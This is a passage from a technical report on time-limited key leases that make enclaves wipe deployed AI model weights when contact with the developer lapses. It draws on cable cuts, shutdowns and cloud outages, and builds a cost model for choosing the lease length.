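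### Keeping the weights encrypted until each use

If the weights stayed encrypted until the GPU needed them, erasing the key would stop the model almost at once. The wipe routine would have only a key and a small amount of decrypted data to erase, instead of a terabyte.

One way to do this is to keep the encrypted weights in CPU memory and send each part to the GPU when it is needed. If the 1 TB model uses all its weights for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it produces, each GPU has to read 125 GB per token. This takes about 0.016 seconds from its own memory but 12.5 seconds over the encrypted connection, so the model would run about 800 times more slowly.

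Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models in the benchmark, uses 6 billion of its 229 billion. A 1 TB model with the same proportion would need about 26 GB per token, or 3.3 GB per GPU, so one user would wait a third of a second for each token. With many users at once, different tokens need different parts of the model, and the total approaches 1 TB. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* advises against streaming weights while a model is serving. NVIDIA warns that the lower transfer speed in confidential mode can slow workloads that depend heavily on sending data to the GPU.

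The GPU could instead keep the encrypted weights in its own memory and decrypt them there, but it would have to decrypt up to 8 TB per second to keep up with that memory. A single CPU core in the benchmark managed at most about 13.9 GB per second, so matching one GPU would take about 575 cores. Dedicated circuits in the GPU could be far more efficient, and the RTX PRO 6000 shows that NVIDIA can build memory encryption into a product. But that card's memory is several times slower than HBM, so this example doesn't show whether encryption could keep up with a large data-center GPU.

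A developer might try to reduce the delay by streaming only a small but essential part of the model. If 0.1% of the weights stayed in CPU memory, each GPU would receive 125 megabytes per token, which takes about 0.0125 seconds. That would still nearly double the time per token unless the transfer overlapped with other work. The benefit is also doubtful, because someone who stole the other 99.9% might be able to retrain the missing part.

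Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a defense with much lower overhead. Inference software usually stores weights in large, continuous blocks, so an attacker who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM shuffles the weights and scatters them across physical memory, while a map lets the legitimate software find them. Jain and colleagues report speeds close to normal on Llama and Qwen models and strong resistance to memory-copying attacks.

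Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make theft more expensive and do not claim that it keeps the weights secret. It does not protect against someone who can read the map or who controls the hypervisor under the serving software, so a foreign deployment would still need confidential mode to hide the map from the host. Erasing the map at a lapse would be quick, but all the weights would still be in memory, and a captor with enough time might reassemble them. CloakLM would be a useful extra layer in case the wipe fails.

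For now, most developers would do better to keep the weights decrypted in GPU memory and make the wipe as reliable as they can. A wipe takes a fraction of a second and happens only when a lease lapses, whereas decrypting the weights at each use slows every answer the model gives.

### Evidence of a wipe

A disconnected enclave can't report its wipe to the developer at the time, but before halting it could sign a receipt stating that it had wiped its secrets. The receipt would also give the reading on the enclave's protected counter and the nonce from its last grant. An attestation bound to the receipt would show that approved software had produced it. The host could store the receipt on disk and deliver it after the link returned, or send it by satellite phone, since it would be only a few kilobytes.

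Such a receipt doesn't need a fresh nonce from home, because a host gains nothing by replaying a genuine receipt. Once an enclave has wiped its weights and halted, it can't get them back, so the receipt remains true. If the site later reloads the model, it uses a new enclave with its own lease and eventually its own receipt.

A missing receipt proves little, because the host may have lost it or refused to send it. A genuine receipt shows that approved software reached the end of its wipe routine, but not that the routine found every copy. An intruder who took over the enclave after startup could also produce a false one.

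Cryptographers have designed stricter *proofs of erasure* for small devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, and the device must then prove that it is storing all of it, which leaves no room for the old contents. For eight B200 GPUs, this would require about 1.5 TB of random data. Sending that much would take about 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit link, which a disconnected site doesn't have. The host could also cheat by storing the random data on its own disks and answering on the GPUs' behalf. Even an honest proof would cover only those GPUs and would not rule out an earlier copy of the weights.

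The developer can get much better evidence about the site's master key, because it destroys that key in its own building. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft includes a sample certificate for recording an erasure. The developer's staff could witness the destruction of the key and its backups and then sign such a certificate for the encrypted files abroad, but nobody at home could honestly sign one for the GPUs.

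## What the Red Sea cable cuts and other outages would do to renewals

An outage that lasts longer than the lease shuts down an honest site, and submarine cables fail often enough for this to be a practical concern. Mauldin (2026), in *Navigating Hostile Waters*, puts the number of faults worldwide at around 200 a year, most of them caused by anchors and fishing. But a cable can stay broken for months while the networks that used it lose contact for only a few minutes, or not at all. A developer choosing a lease length therefore has to consider how long contact was lost, which is much harder to find out than the repair time.

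### The Red Sea in February 2024

In February 2024, missiles fired from Houthi-controlled Yemen hit a cargo ship, the *Rubymar*. The crew dropped anchor and abandoned ship, and the *Rubymar* drifted until it sank on 2 March. On 24 February, three cables failed nearby: Seacom, AAE-1 and EIG. Madory, in *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?*, called the ship's dragging anchor the leading theory but said nobody had confirmed it. Mauldin now gives it as the cause. Some early reports counted four cables because Seacom and Tata's TGN-Eurasia are two names for the same cable (TeleGeography, 2024).

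The telecoms company HGC estimated that the cuts affected 25% of the traffic flowing through the Red Sea (TTNews, 2024). That probably overstates the sudden loss, because EIG had been out of service since December. Estimates of the Red Sea's importance vary widely. Cochrane (2026), in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, says about 30% of global traffic uses the route through Egypt and the Red Sea. Mauldin told Reuters that the Red Sea's capacity accounts for about 3% of global international demand (The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, 2026). Neither figure is much help in judging a particular data center, which may depend on these cables heavily or hardly at all.

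The repairs took six months. A repair ship needs a permit to enter the waters where the fault is, and then has to stay still above it, which is dangerous when ships are under attack. Yemen also had two rival governments. Bloomberg's *Full Repairs to Damaged Red Sea Internet Cables Delayed* (2024) reported in May that the internationally recognized one had approved repairs to Seacom and EIG but refused AAE-1 because of a dispute with one of that cable's owners. The Houthi authorities wanted ships to get a permit from them as well. AAE-1 was nonetheless repaired first. Solon and Hatem's *Damaged Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea* (2024) reported in mid-July that it was working again while the same ship waited to repair the other two, but they could not establish how its owners had got permission.

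A six-month loss of contact would outlast any lease short enough to be useful, but most networks switched to other cables. Madory traced this in records of BGP, the system networks use to share which addresses they can reach. When AAE-1 apparently failed at 09:51 UTC, one route belonging to Etisalat, a large Emirati operator, lost two of the international carriers connecting it to the rest of the internet. Two other carriers replaced them, and a third carried more of the traffic than before. BGP records don't show whether every message arrived, but an enclave connected through Etisalat would very likely have renewed its lease within minutes.

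An enclave behind King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a Saudi research institution, might have been unable to renew its lease. Madory found that the institution reached the outside world only through Tata, and its route disappeared at 09:46, when Seacom went down. Without a route, even a small renewal message can't get through. A Tanzanian bank's network provider had two carriers, but it lost Tata when Seacom failed and Cogent five minutes later, when AAE-1 failed. Buying from two carriers gives little protection if both use cables on the same stretch of seabed.

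### The cuts near Jeddah in September 2025

The next large break came on the night of 5–6 September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, traced the disruption to the SMW4 and IMEWE cables near Jeddah. Techzine (2025) also listed FALCON among the damaged cables, and later accounts included EIG. Gulf News (2025) reported that the International Cable Protection Committee thought a commercial ship had probably caused the damage by dragging its anchor.

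Microsoft said the disruption to Azure, its cloud service, began at 05:45 UTC on 6 September. In a notice reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the company warned of higher latency (longer delays) but said that "network traffic is not interrupted" because it had rerouted the traffic. The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025) reported that Microsoft considered the issues resolved by 7 September, although SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025) noted that the company was still warning of delays that evening. Mauldin wrote in March 2026 that crews had needed five months to repair three of the four cut cables and that the fourth was still out of service.

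The damage affected other networks about seven hours before Microsoft's start time. *Submarine cable cuts at Jeddah impact connectivity in the Indian subcontinent* (Bhatia, 2025) dates the jump in delays between Europe and India to 04:00 Indian time (22:30 UTC on 5 September). The cables may have failed one after another, or Microsoft may have had enough spare capacity to absorb the first breaks.

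Bhatia also traced the new path from a server in Europe to the Indian operator Airtel. It crossed the Atlantic to Washington, continued to Los Angeles and reached India over the Pacific. The round trip took 335 milliseconds, and all ten test packets arrived. (Ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of packets were going missing, all ten would get through about once in 18 tries.)

Larger sets of measurements are more mixed. In *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News*, Hicks found that long-distance connections, such as Amazon's to Europe, slowed by 100 to 200 milliseconds with negligible packet loss. Connections from Riyadh and regional routes through Jeddah did lose packets. In *How the Internet routed around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, Stergiopoulos (2025) compared several cable breaks using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. After two Baltic cables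 broke in November 2024, delays rose by up to 20 milliseconds and packet loss did not increase noticeably. After the Red Sea cuts, delays between France and India rose by about 100 milliseconds, and packet loss also increased.

The cuts disrupted the Emirati operator du more than the cloud companies. In a podcast from Kentik (2025), a network-monitoring company, Madory said that every cloud provider it tracks had slowed but stayed online. Du lost some of its international carriers and, a few hours later, began using a new one, Gulf Bridge International, which has an overland route through Iraq to Turkey. Madory assumed that arranging this had taken some frantic phone calls and probably some money. If the enclaves behind du had lost contact completely, a 15-minute lease would have expired before the new route was in place, and they would have needed a lease of several hours to keep running.

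### Slow links, lost packets and small messages

The extra delay would hardly have affected a renewal. The earlier estimate for a renewal from another continent was 2 seconds, with eight trips across the network. Adding 200 milliseconds to each trip would raise it to 3.6 seconds.

Lost capacity is unlikely to matter either. A heartbeat is a few kilobytes, though reports and certificates for eight GPUs could make it larger. Even at 50 kilobytes each, the 14 renewals a second from a 100,000-GPU cluster would need less than 6 megabits per second, about as much as one high-definition video stream. The operator should still give this traffic priority, because otherwise it would queue with everything else on a crowded cable.

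Packet loss is more serious, since a renewal fails if too many of its messages disappear. Software normally resends lost packets, so it takes heavy loss to make a whole exchange fail. Suppose, pessimistically, that each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that a lease lapses before the next success is then

$$q^{\,L/h - 1}$$

because an enclave makes L/h − 1 attempts before expiry. A 15-minute lease with a heartbeat every minute gets 14 attempts. If half of all attempts fail, the chance of 14 failures in a row is 1 in 16,384. An enclave would renew successfully about 720 times a day and would lapse about once every 23 days. That may sound tolerable, but a cluster of 12,500 enclaves would lose about 550 of them every day, for as long as the bad connection lasted.

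A six-hour lease with a 15-minute heartbeat allows 23 renewal attempts, and the same cluster would lose about one enclave every two weeks. Retrying every minute after a failed heartbeat would make even that loss very unlikely. Real failures bunch together, so both leases would do worse than these estimates, but the longer one is much better able to survive an hour of failed heartbeats.

On this evidence, a site on a well-connected cloud network could probably have renewed either a 15-minute or a six-hour lease in time during the 2025 cuts. A site in Riyadh, or one connected through du, might not have renewed a 15-minute lease in time.

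### Shutdowns and selective blocks

Governments can close every internet route at once, which ships' anchors rarely do. The Egyptian government took almost the whole country offline on 28 January 2011 and restored access on 2 February. The Taliban cut off Afghanistan for about two days from 29 September 2025. The Indian government kept ordinary internet access off in Kashmir for more than five months from August 2019. None of these places hosted leased AI models, but a lease might have to withstand outages of similar length.

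A six-hour lease would have lapsed in all three. The enclaves can't detect why a link failed, so they would shut off the model whether a government had cut the connection to stop a protest or soldiers had seized the building. Users inside the country would also lose access, even though they might still have been able to reach the model over domestic networks.

Shutdowns often have exceptions, though. Egypt left one provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, connected for the first three days. A host government that wanted to keep a large data center running could probably exempt the center's renewals. The exemption would give the government a bargaining tool, because it could withdraw the exemption at any time.

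A block can stop some kinds of traffic without shutting down the whole network. For 74 minutes on 19 August 2025, connections between China and the rest of the world failed if they used port 443, the standard channel for encrypted web traffic. Hicks found forged messages that triggered both ends to close the connection. This resembled the behavior of China's national filtering system, but Hicks could not determine the cause. Other ports, including 22 and 8443, kept working. If a home key service had accepted renewals only on port 443, every 15-minute lease held by an enclave in China would have expired, even though the cables were intact. Listening on several ports takes almost no extra work and would have prevented this.

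Accidents on land also disrupt internet service for hours. SecurityBrief describes cable breaks in South Africa on 27 September 2025 that disrupted Telkom for six hours and reduced its traffic by as much as half. In Haiti, two fiber cuts on 26 August reduced Digicel's traffic by 80% for several hours. These percentages are hard to translate into failed lease renewals, because losing half the traffic could mean that every customer has a poor connection or that half of them have none.

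### Damage in the Gulf in 2026

The Iranian attacks of March 2026 are the closest thing so far to a wartime test of cloud computing. 404 Media reported that the first strike on an Amazon data center in the UAE came at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into *availability zones*, separate sites meant to back one another up. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Several large banks reported outages, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, went down. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted Amazon as expecting recovery "to be prolonged." Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the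 Bahrain region again later that month.

The length of a lease would have made little difference in the damaged buildings. Amazon said the strikes had disrupted power and that firefighting had caused water damage. Any restart ends a lease, so an enclave that lost power would need a new first grant even if its lease had days left.

In a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, Amazon said that the third UAE zone continued to operate normally but that some services suffered because they depended on the damaged zones. A developer could similarly lose contact with enclaves in an undamaged building if their network route to the developer, or the software that sends their heartbeats, relied on a building that had been hit. A test that disconnects each neighboring site in turn would reveal these dependencies in advance.

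A strike on a data center may also be a good reason to let leases lapse. If part of the building is on fire and the rest still has power, firefighters and repair crews need to get in, and the developer can't be sure who is near the servers. It may prefer to refuse renewals there and move its users to another region, as Amazon advised its customers to do.

Cables could be next, although Cochrane wrote in May that none in the Strait of Hormuz had yet been damaged. On 21 October a senior officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said Iran could target seven major cables there if it came under attack, according to The Straits Times. Another Iranian official said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. In November, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four ships that had slowed, circled and switched off their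 tracking systems near important cables.

For a site in the UAE, an attack in the strait would probably slow renewals without stopping them. Most of the country's cables land at Fujairah, on the Gulf of Oman outside the strait, and it also has overland links to its neighbors. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar would depend more on their land connections through Saudi Arabia, which might not be able to carry all the diverted traffic. Mauldin also found that only one of the regional repair company's five ships was inside the Gulf in March. If the strait were closed, that ship would have to do all the repairs inside the Gulf.

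A site would be in more danger if attackers damaged cables in the strait and the Red Sea at the same time, or if its host country had few connections. In Syria, damage to a single cable to Egypt severely disrupted internet service nationwide, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.

### Failures at the home end

A failure of the home key service, like a long failure at NVIDIA or Intel, could end every lease worldwide at about the same time.

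Renewals may fail even when the link looks healthy. On 3 September 2025, users around the world could not log in to the email service Mailchimp for about 35 minutes. Hicks found that the network and web servers were working and that the fault was in the systems behind them, probably a database or the login service. A key service could fail in the same way, promptly answering every heartbeat with an error. The enclave should treat such an error as a failed attempt and keep trying.

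The largest cloud companies had much longer failures in 2025. On 12 June, a faulty policy record crashed the software that authorizes requests to Google Cloud. The record had spread to Google's regions worldwide within seconds, so a key service and its backup in a second Google region could both have failed. Most regions recovered within about three hours, but the whole incident lasted more than seven. On 29 October, a bad configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door for about eight hours. Front Door directs users' traffic to many applications on Azure, so enclaves could have been unable to reach a key service behind it even while the service was running normally.

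The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 is the most instructive for key leases. A software fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region deleted the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about 15 hours.

Expired leases caused part of the delay. Amazon's system for starting virtual machines holds a lease on each physical server and has to renew it regularly. These leases expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that the requests timed out before the system could finish them, and it had to start again. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and restoring all the leases took about three hours. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, because an expired lease only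 prevented Amazon from starting new ones on that server.

A key lease is stricter, because running enclaves have to stop when it expires. A similar jam at the home key service could therefore turn a three-hour failure into a worldwide lapse of leases. If 12,500 enclaves retried every minute, the service would receive about 208 requests a second instead of the usual 14 while it was recovering. The service should renew the leases closest to expiry first and tell the other enclaves to wait.

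The developer has more control over this kind of failure than over a cable in Yemeni waters. It can run the home key service on two unrelated clouds, or on one cloud and its own machines. Both copies would need to be kept up to date with revocations, because a copy that missed one could go on renewing the leases of a seized site.

### Which leases would have survived

To compare the events, we assume a heartbeat every minute for the 15-minute lease, every 15 minutes for the six-hour lease and every hour for the seven-day lease. Each lease is then guaranteed to survive without contact only for its length minus its heartbeat interval (L − h), which is 14 minutes, 5 hours and 45 minutes, and 6 days and 23 hours, respectively. For failures at the home end, we also assume in the table that the key service relied on the part that broke and had no backup elsewhere.

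| Event | Duration | Did small messages get through? | 15 minutes | 6 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea 2024, behind Etisalat | Repairs took 6 months | Very likely, by other carriers | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
| Red Sea 2024, Saudi network with one carrier | Unknown | No, until it found another route | Probably lapses | Unclear | Unclear |
| Red Sea 2025, on a large cloud network | Repairs took 5 months or more | Yes, more slowly | Survives | Survives | Survives |
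| Red Sea 2025, behind du | A few hours until the new carrier | Unclear | At risk | Probably survives | Survives |
| Port 443 block, China, 2025 | 74 minutes | Only on other ports | Lapses | Survives | Survives |
| Telkom, South Africa, 2025 | 6 hours | For some customers | At risk | At risk | Survives |
| Afghanistan shutdown, 2025 | About 2 days | No | Lapses | Lapses | Survives |
| Egypt shutdown, 2011 | About 5 days | Only through exempt networks | Lapses | Lapses | Survives |
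| Kashmir shutdown, 2019–20 | More than 5 months | No, on ordinary connections | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Amazon zones hit in the UAE, 2026 | Prolonged | No, where power failed | Ends with the power | Ends with the power | Ends with the power |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 3 hours in most regions, over 7 in total | No | Lapses | Survives in most regions | Survives |
| Amazon, October 2025 | 3 hours for the database, 15 in total | No | Lapses | Survives if it needed only the database | Survives |
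| Azure, October 2025 | About 8 hours | No, through Front Door | Lapses | Probably lapses | Survives |

The 15-minute lease can expire even during minor outages. The seven-day lease would outlast nearly all outages, but it would also let anyone who seized the model run it for up to a week.

The Azure and Amazon failures threaten the six-hour lease about as much as anything that happened to the cables, and the developer could deal with both failures by keeping a second key service elsewhere. A second service at home doesn't help in a shutdown, when the government of the country hosting the enclave closes every route out. A lease would have to last more than five days to survive the shutdown in Egypt.

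## Choosing the lease length

A longer lease withstands more outages but gives a captor more time with the model, so the developer has to put a price on both risks. The cost model below is an original illustration with invented dollar figures, but it can still show which facts about a site matter most and how much a wrong guess would cost.

### A cost model for one site

Suppose captors seize the site s times a year on average, and each hour they hold a running enclave costs the developer v. This includes the cost of captors using the model and having more time to attack the hardware. In the worst case, captors get the whole lease of L hours each time, so seizures cost an average of s·v·L a year.

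Ordinary outages break the connection m times a year and last u hours on average. An outage shorter than the lease costs nothing in this model. If an outage outlasts the lease, the enclaves wipe their weights, and the developer loses c per hour until the link returns, plus a fixed cost F to restart the service.

The model also needs a distribution of outage lengths. The simplest choice is the exponential distribution, in which the chance that an outage lasts longer than L is e^(−L/u). This distribution is memoryless, meaning that an outage that has already lasted five hours will last another u hours on average, just like one that has only begun. Each outage that outlasts the lease therefore costs uc + F on average, whatever the lease length.

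Adding the two costs gives the yearly total:

$$C(L) = s\,v\,L + m\,(u\,c + F)\,e^{-L/u}$$

Each extra hour of lease adds the same amount, s·v, to the cost of seizures. It also reduces the cost of outages, but by less each time, because fewer and fewer outages last that long. The total is lowest when the next hour would cost exactly as much as it saves:

$$s\,v = \frac{m\,(u\,c + F)}{u}\,e^{-L/u}$$

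Solving for L gives the best lease length:

$$L^* = u \,\ln\!\left[\frac{m\,(u\,c + F)}{u\,s\,v}\right]$$

The ratio in brackets is the saving from lengthening a very short lease slightly, divided by the added cost. If the ratio is 8, the longer lease saves eight dollars in outages for every dollar it adds in exposure. If the ratio is below 1, even this first increase costs more than it saves, so the lease should be as short as the heartbeats allow.

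The formula assumes that the time between heartbeats is much shorter than L. Both s and v are hard to estimate, but they appear only as a product, so the developer doesn't need to estimate them separately. It only has to decide how much it would pay each year to shorten a captor's time with the model by one hour.

### Frequent short outages and rare long ones

Suppose a site has a 1% chance of seizure each year (s = 0.01) and an hour of exposure costs $10 million. Each hour of lease length then has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. An hour of lost service also costs $100,000 in this example, and each restart costs $200,000.

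If the site has four outages a year that last two hours on average, each lapse costs 2 × $100,000 + $200,000, or $400,000. Four of them would cost $1.6 million. Dividing this by u·s·v, which is $200,000, gives a ratio of 8, so the best lease is

$$L^* = 2 \ln 8 \approx 4.2\ \text{hours}$$

One outage in eight would outlast the lease, so the site would lose its model about once every two years. Since the site would be captured only once a century, about 50 lapses would shut down an honest site for every one that stopped a captor.

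Now suppose the site has one outage every five years (m = 0.2), lasting 48 hours on average. Each lapse costs $5 million, an average of $1 million a year, but u·s·v is now $4.8 million, so the ratio is only about 0.2. The first extra hour of lease would still cost $100,000 a year but would save only about $21,000, because a typical two-day outage would outlast the lease anyway. Lengthening the lease by any amount would therefore cost more than it saves.

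| Lease length | Yearly cost of seizures | Seizures plus frequent short outages | Seizures plus rare long outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $0.03 million | $1.44 million | $1.02 million |
| 1 hour | $0.10 million | $1.07 million | $1.08 million |
| 4.2 hours | $0.42 million | $0.62 million | $1.34 million |
| 6 hours | $0.60 million | $0.68 million | $1.48 million |
| 24 hours | $2.40 million | $2.40 million | $3.01 million |
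| 7 days | $16.8 million | $16.8 million | $16.8 million |

With short outages, the total cost changes little near its lowest point, so the developer doesn't need precise inputs. A six-hour lease costs only about $64,000 a year more than the best lease length, but a seven-day lease costs about 27 times as much as the best.

A real site would probably have both short and long outages. Combining the figures for both gives a best lease of about 4.6 hours, only slightly longer than with short outages alone. Long outages would still cost about $0.9 million a year, more than half the total. To cut that cost by 90% through the lease alone, the developer would have to extend it to about 110 hours, which would add more than $10 million a year in exposure. A backup link that worked in nine out of ten long outages would save about $800,000 a year without giving a captor any extra time.

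If captors leave the link up, the yearly cost rises by s·v·D, where D is the time the developer takes to notice them. This doesn't depend on L, so it doesn't change the best lease length. But noticing an hour sooner would save $100,000 a year in such cases, as much as shortening the lease by an hour, without causing extra lapses.

The best length also varies by country, because the risk of seizure does. If the chance of seizure were 0.1% a year, the site with short outages would do best with a lease of 8.8 hours. At 10% a year, the ratio would fall to 0.8, and the lease should be as short as possible. If each grant states its own length, the developer can shorten the lease at the next heartbeat when a crisis begins. But a hostile host could withhold the shorter grant and keep using the older one until it expired, so the developer should shorten the lease ahead of any expected trouble.

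### Long tails

Under an exponential distribution, very long outages are almost impossible. With a two-hour average and four outages a year, the site would lose contact for more than a day about once in 40,000 years. The recent record of shutdowns and cloud failures makes that hard to believe. Outages also have very different causes, and one that has lasted a day probably has a different cause from those that engineers fix in two hours.

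A distribution with a longer tail can have the same two-hour average. One example is a Pareto distribution in which the chance that an outage lasts longer than L hours is

$$\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)^{-2}$$

The site would then be out of contact for more than a day about once in 42 years. An outage that had already lasted L hours would continue for another L + 2 hours on average, so the longer an outage had lasted, the longer it would be expected to continue.

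With the figures from the first case, this shortens the best lease from 4.2 hours to 3.3, because many of the costly outages now last so long that an extra hour or two of lease wouldn't cover them. The total cost rises from about $616,000 to $746,000 a year. A developer that wrongly assumed an exponential distribution and chose 4.2 hours would pay only about $14,000 a year more than necessary.

The shape of the tail of the outage distribution matters far more to a developer considering a long lease. A one-day lease would be the best choice only if an hour of exposure cost about $500 with exponential outages, or about $270,000 with Pareto outages. A developer should therefore examine the longest outages on record before ruling out a lease of a day or more, especially for a site where it thinks seizure would do little harm.

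### Attacks that need a minimum time

The model also assumes that every hour of exposure does the same harm. But some attacks do no harm until they succeed, then do a great deal at once. If captors need a certain number of hours with a running enclave to extract the weights, a lease could prevent the whole loss if it expires even slightly before then, and none of it otherwise.

Suppose such an attack takes two hours. Shortening the lease from 4.2 hours to 1.9 would cost the first site about $193,000 a year in extra lapses, after subtracting the savings on exposure. With a 1% yearly chance of seizure, the shorter lease would be worth the money if the theft would cost more than about $19 million. A leading developer would probably value its weights at far more than that. If the attack takes ten hours, the 4.2-hour lease already stops it, as long as the developer notices the seizure within about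 six hours or the captors cut the link at the start.

The developer probably won't know exactly how long an attack takes, and attackers may get faster with practice. The developer could treat its estimate as an upper limit on the lease length and use the cost formula to choose a shorter lease.

This works only against attacks on an enclave that is still running, such as exploiting a bug in the inference software or measuring its power use. It doesn't stop a captor who pauses the enclave and attacks the chips.

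### Outages that the host causes

In the model, seizures and outages are unrelated. A host government can cause both, and it can also learn how the developer responds.

With a 15-minute lease, the host can make every enclave at the site wipe its weights by cutting the link for 15 minutes and calling it a fault. It could repeat this whenever it wanted to put pressure on the developer, and each outage might pass for an accident. With a six-hour lease, it would have to keep the link down for six hours, which is harder to explain. This is a reason to prefer a somewhat longer lease than the formula gives, although a host that doesn't mind being caught can still cut the power.

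A host could also prolong outages to obtain a longer lease. If the developer recalculates the best length every year from recent outages, and the host makes the average outage last eight hours instead of two, the formula would give 12.9 hours, about three times as long as before. A host planning a seizure would gain almost nine more hours with the model.

Gray and Cheriton suggested that a file server could set its lease terms automatically from the traffic it observed, and planned to study such policies. Automatic adjustment is reasonable when failures are accidental, but a host abroad could cause outages deliberately. The developer should therefore estimate m and u from outages that the host is unlikely to have caused, such as those due to storms, ship anchors damaging cables, or failures of the developer's own key service. It should also require a person to approve any increase in the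 lease length.

### How Gray and Cheriton chose ten seconds

The file leases of 1989 lasted seconds because their costs were different. A longer lease saved messages to the server, but it also meant a longer wait for anyone who wanted to change a file after a workstation had crashed. Gray and Cheriton calculated the number of messages per second that the server would have to handle to keep the copies consistent:

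$$\frac{2NR}{1 + R\,t_c} + N\,S\,W$$

Here N is the number of workstations, R is how often each one reads a file, W is how often it writes one, S is the number of workstations sharing the file, and t_c is the lease's effective length at the workstation. Each renewal takes two messages and covers the read that prompted it and about R·t_c later ones, so longer leases spread those messages over more reads. The last term is for the messages needed to get approval for writes.

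Gray and Cheriton measured file use while a workstation recompiled their file server's software, and found 0.864 reads per second. At that rate, a ten-second lease would cover almost ten reads, cutting renewal traffic to about a tenth of what it would be if the workstation checked on every read. Total traffic at the server fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of the level with leases that never expired, so a longer lease could save little more. On a slower network with a 100-millisecond round trip, responses were 10.1% slower with a ten-second lease than with a permanent one, and 3.6% slower with a 30-second lease. Gray and Cheriton concluded that 10 to 30 seconds would still be adequate.

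Their formula has the same general shape as the cost model for weights, since each second added to the term helps less than the one before. But they left out failures, which they expected to be too rare to affect the average response time. For a key lease, renewals are almost no burden, and failures account for nearly all the downside of a short term. An expired file lease also required only one extra message to the server, whereas an expired key lease shuts down the model.

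Short leases worked better for real file use than the formula predicted, because reads come in bursts and one lease can cover a whole burst. With key leases, heartbeat failures that come in bursts make short leases work less well.

### Kerberos tickets

Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, issues tickets that let a user reach services on a network without entering a password each time. The original tickets lasted eight hours, about one working day. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket* gives the default on Windows networks as 10 hours and recommends a setting between 4 and 10. If tickets last too long, people can keep using a company's network after it disables their accounts. Very short tickets can overload the server that issues them.

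Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for service ticket* explains that the system checks a ticket only when a user opens a new connection, so existing connections continue after the ticket expires. A key lease can't allow work in progress to continue after expiry.

Key leases could also use the two expiry times of Kerberos's renewable tickets, which Neuman (2005) describes in *Kerberos V5*. Each renewal can extend the earlier expiry time, but never past the later one, which stays fixed. At each renewal, the server can check a list of stolen tickets and refuse any on it. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket renewal* advises a total of seven days, after which the user needs an entirely new ticket.

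A key lease could have a similar ceiling. An enclave might renew a six-hour lease for up to a week, then have to restart, attest from the beginning and load the weights again. This would force regular restarts, which can clear an intruder from memory. The enclaves should restart at different times and while the link is working, because a scheduled restart during an outage would shut down the model.

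### Web certificates

The strongest recent support for expiry over revocation comes from the web. A website has a certificate that lets browsers confirm they have reached the real site. Certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lowers the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted for the change, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five issuers abstained and none voted against. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the timetable, which set a limit of 200 days in March 2026 and will lower it to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

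One reason given in the ballot is that a certificate records what was true on the day the issuer checked it. The longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the website has changed hands or that someone else has obtained its key. Revocation is supposed to deal with this, but issuers don't always revoke on time, and browsers may fail to get an answer when they check whether a certificate is still valid. By contrast, the CA/Browser Forum calls expiry dates and their enforcement "incredibly reliable."

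The same reasoning favors a lease over an order to stop. However, the browser that enforces a certificate's expiry date belongs to the user it protects, while the enclave that enforces a key lease is in a building controlled by whoever has seized the hardware.

Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free certificates, has gone further than the rules require. Its announcement, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, introduced certificates that last 160 hours, mainly because revocation is unreliable. They are optional because many website owners haven't fully automated their renewals. Certificates for numerical internet addresses must be this short-lived, however, because those addresses change hands more often than domain names do. A developer could likewise give shorter leases to hosting sites where control is more likely to change.

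The standard Let's Encrypt certificate has lasted 90 days since 2015. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. An enclave renews automatically, so its lease can be too short to renew by hand. Ideally, though, it should give people time to repair whatever stops the renewals.

Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* recommends renewing six-day certificates every two to three days, so a website whose first attempt fails has at least three days to fix the problem. A six-hour lease with a 15-minute heartbeat allows many more attempts, but leaves less than six hours for repairs.

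### Cloud products that work offline

Companies that sell cloud software to run on customers' own hardware also have to decide how long it can run without contacting them. Microsoft's Azure Local, for example, must normally connect to Azure at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but the customer can't create new ones, according to the *Azure Local FAQ*. Microsoft can allow a month because it isn't trying to keep anything secret from the customer. It also sells a version for permanently disconnected sites.

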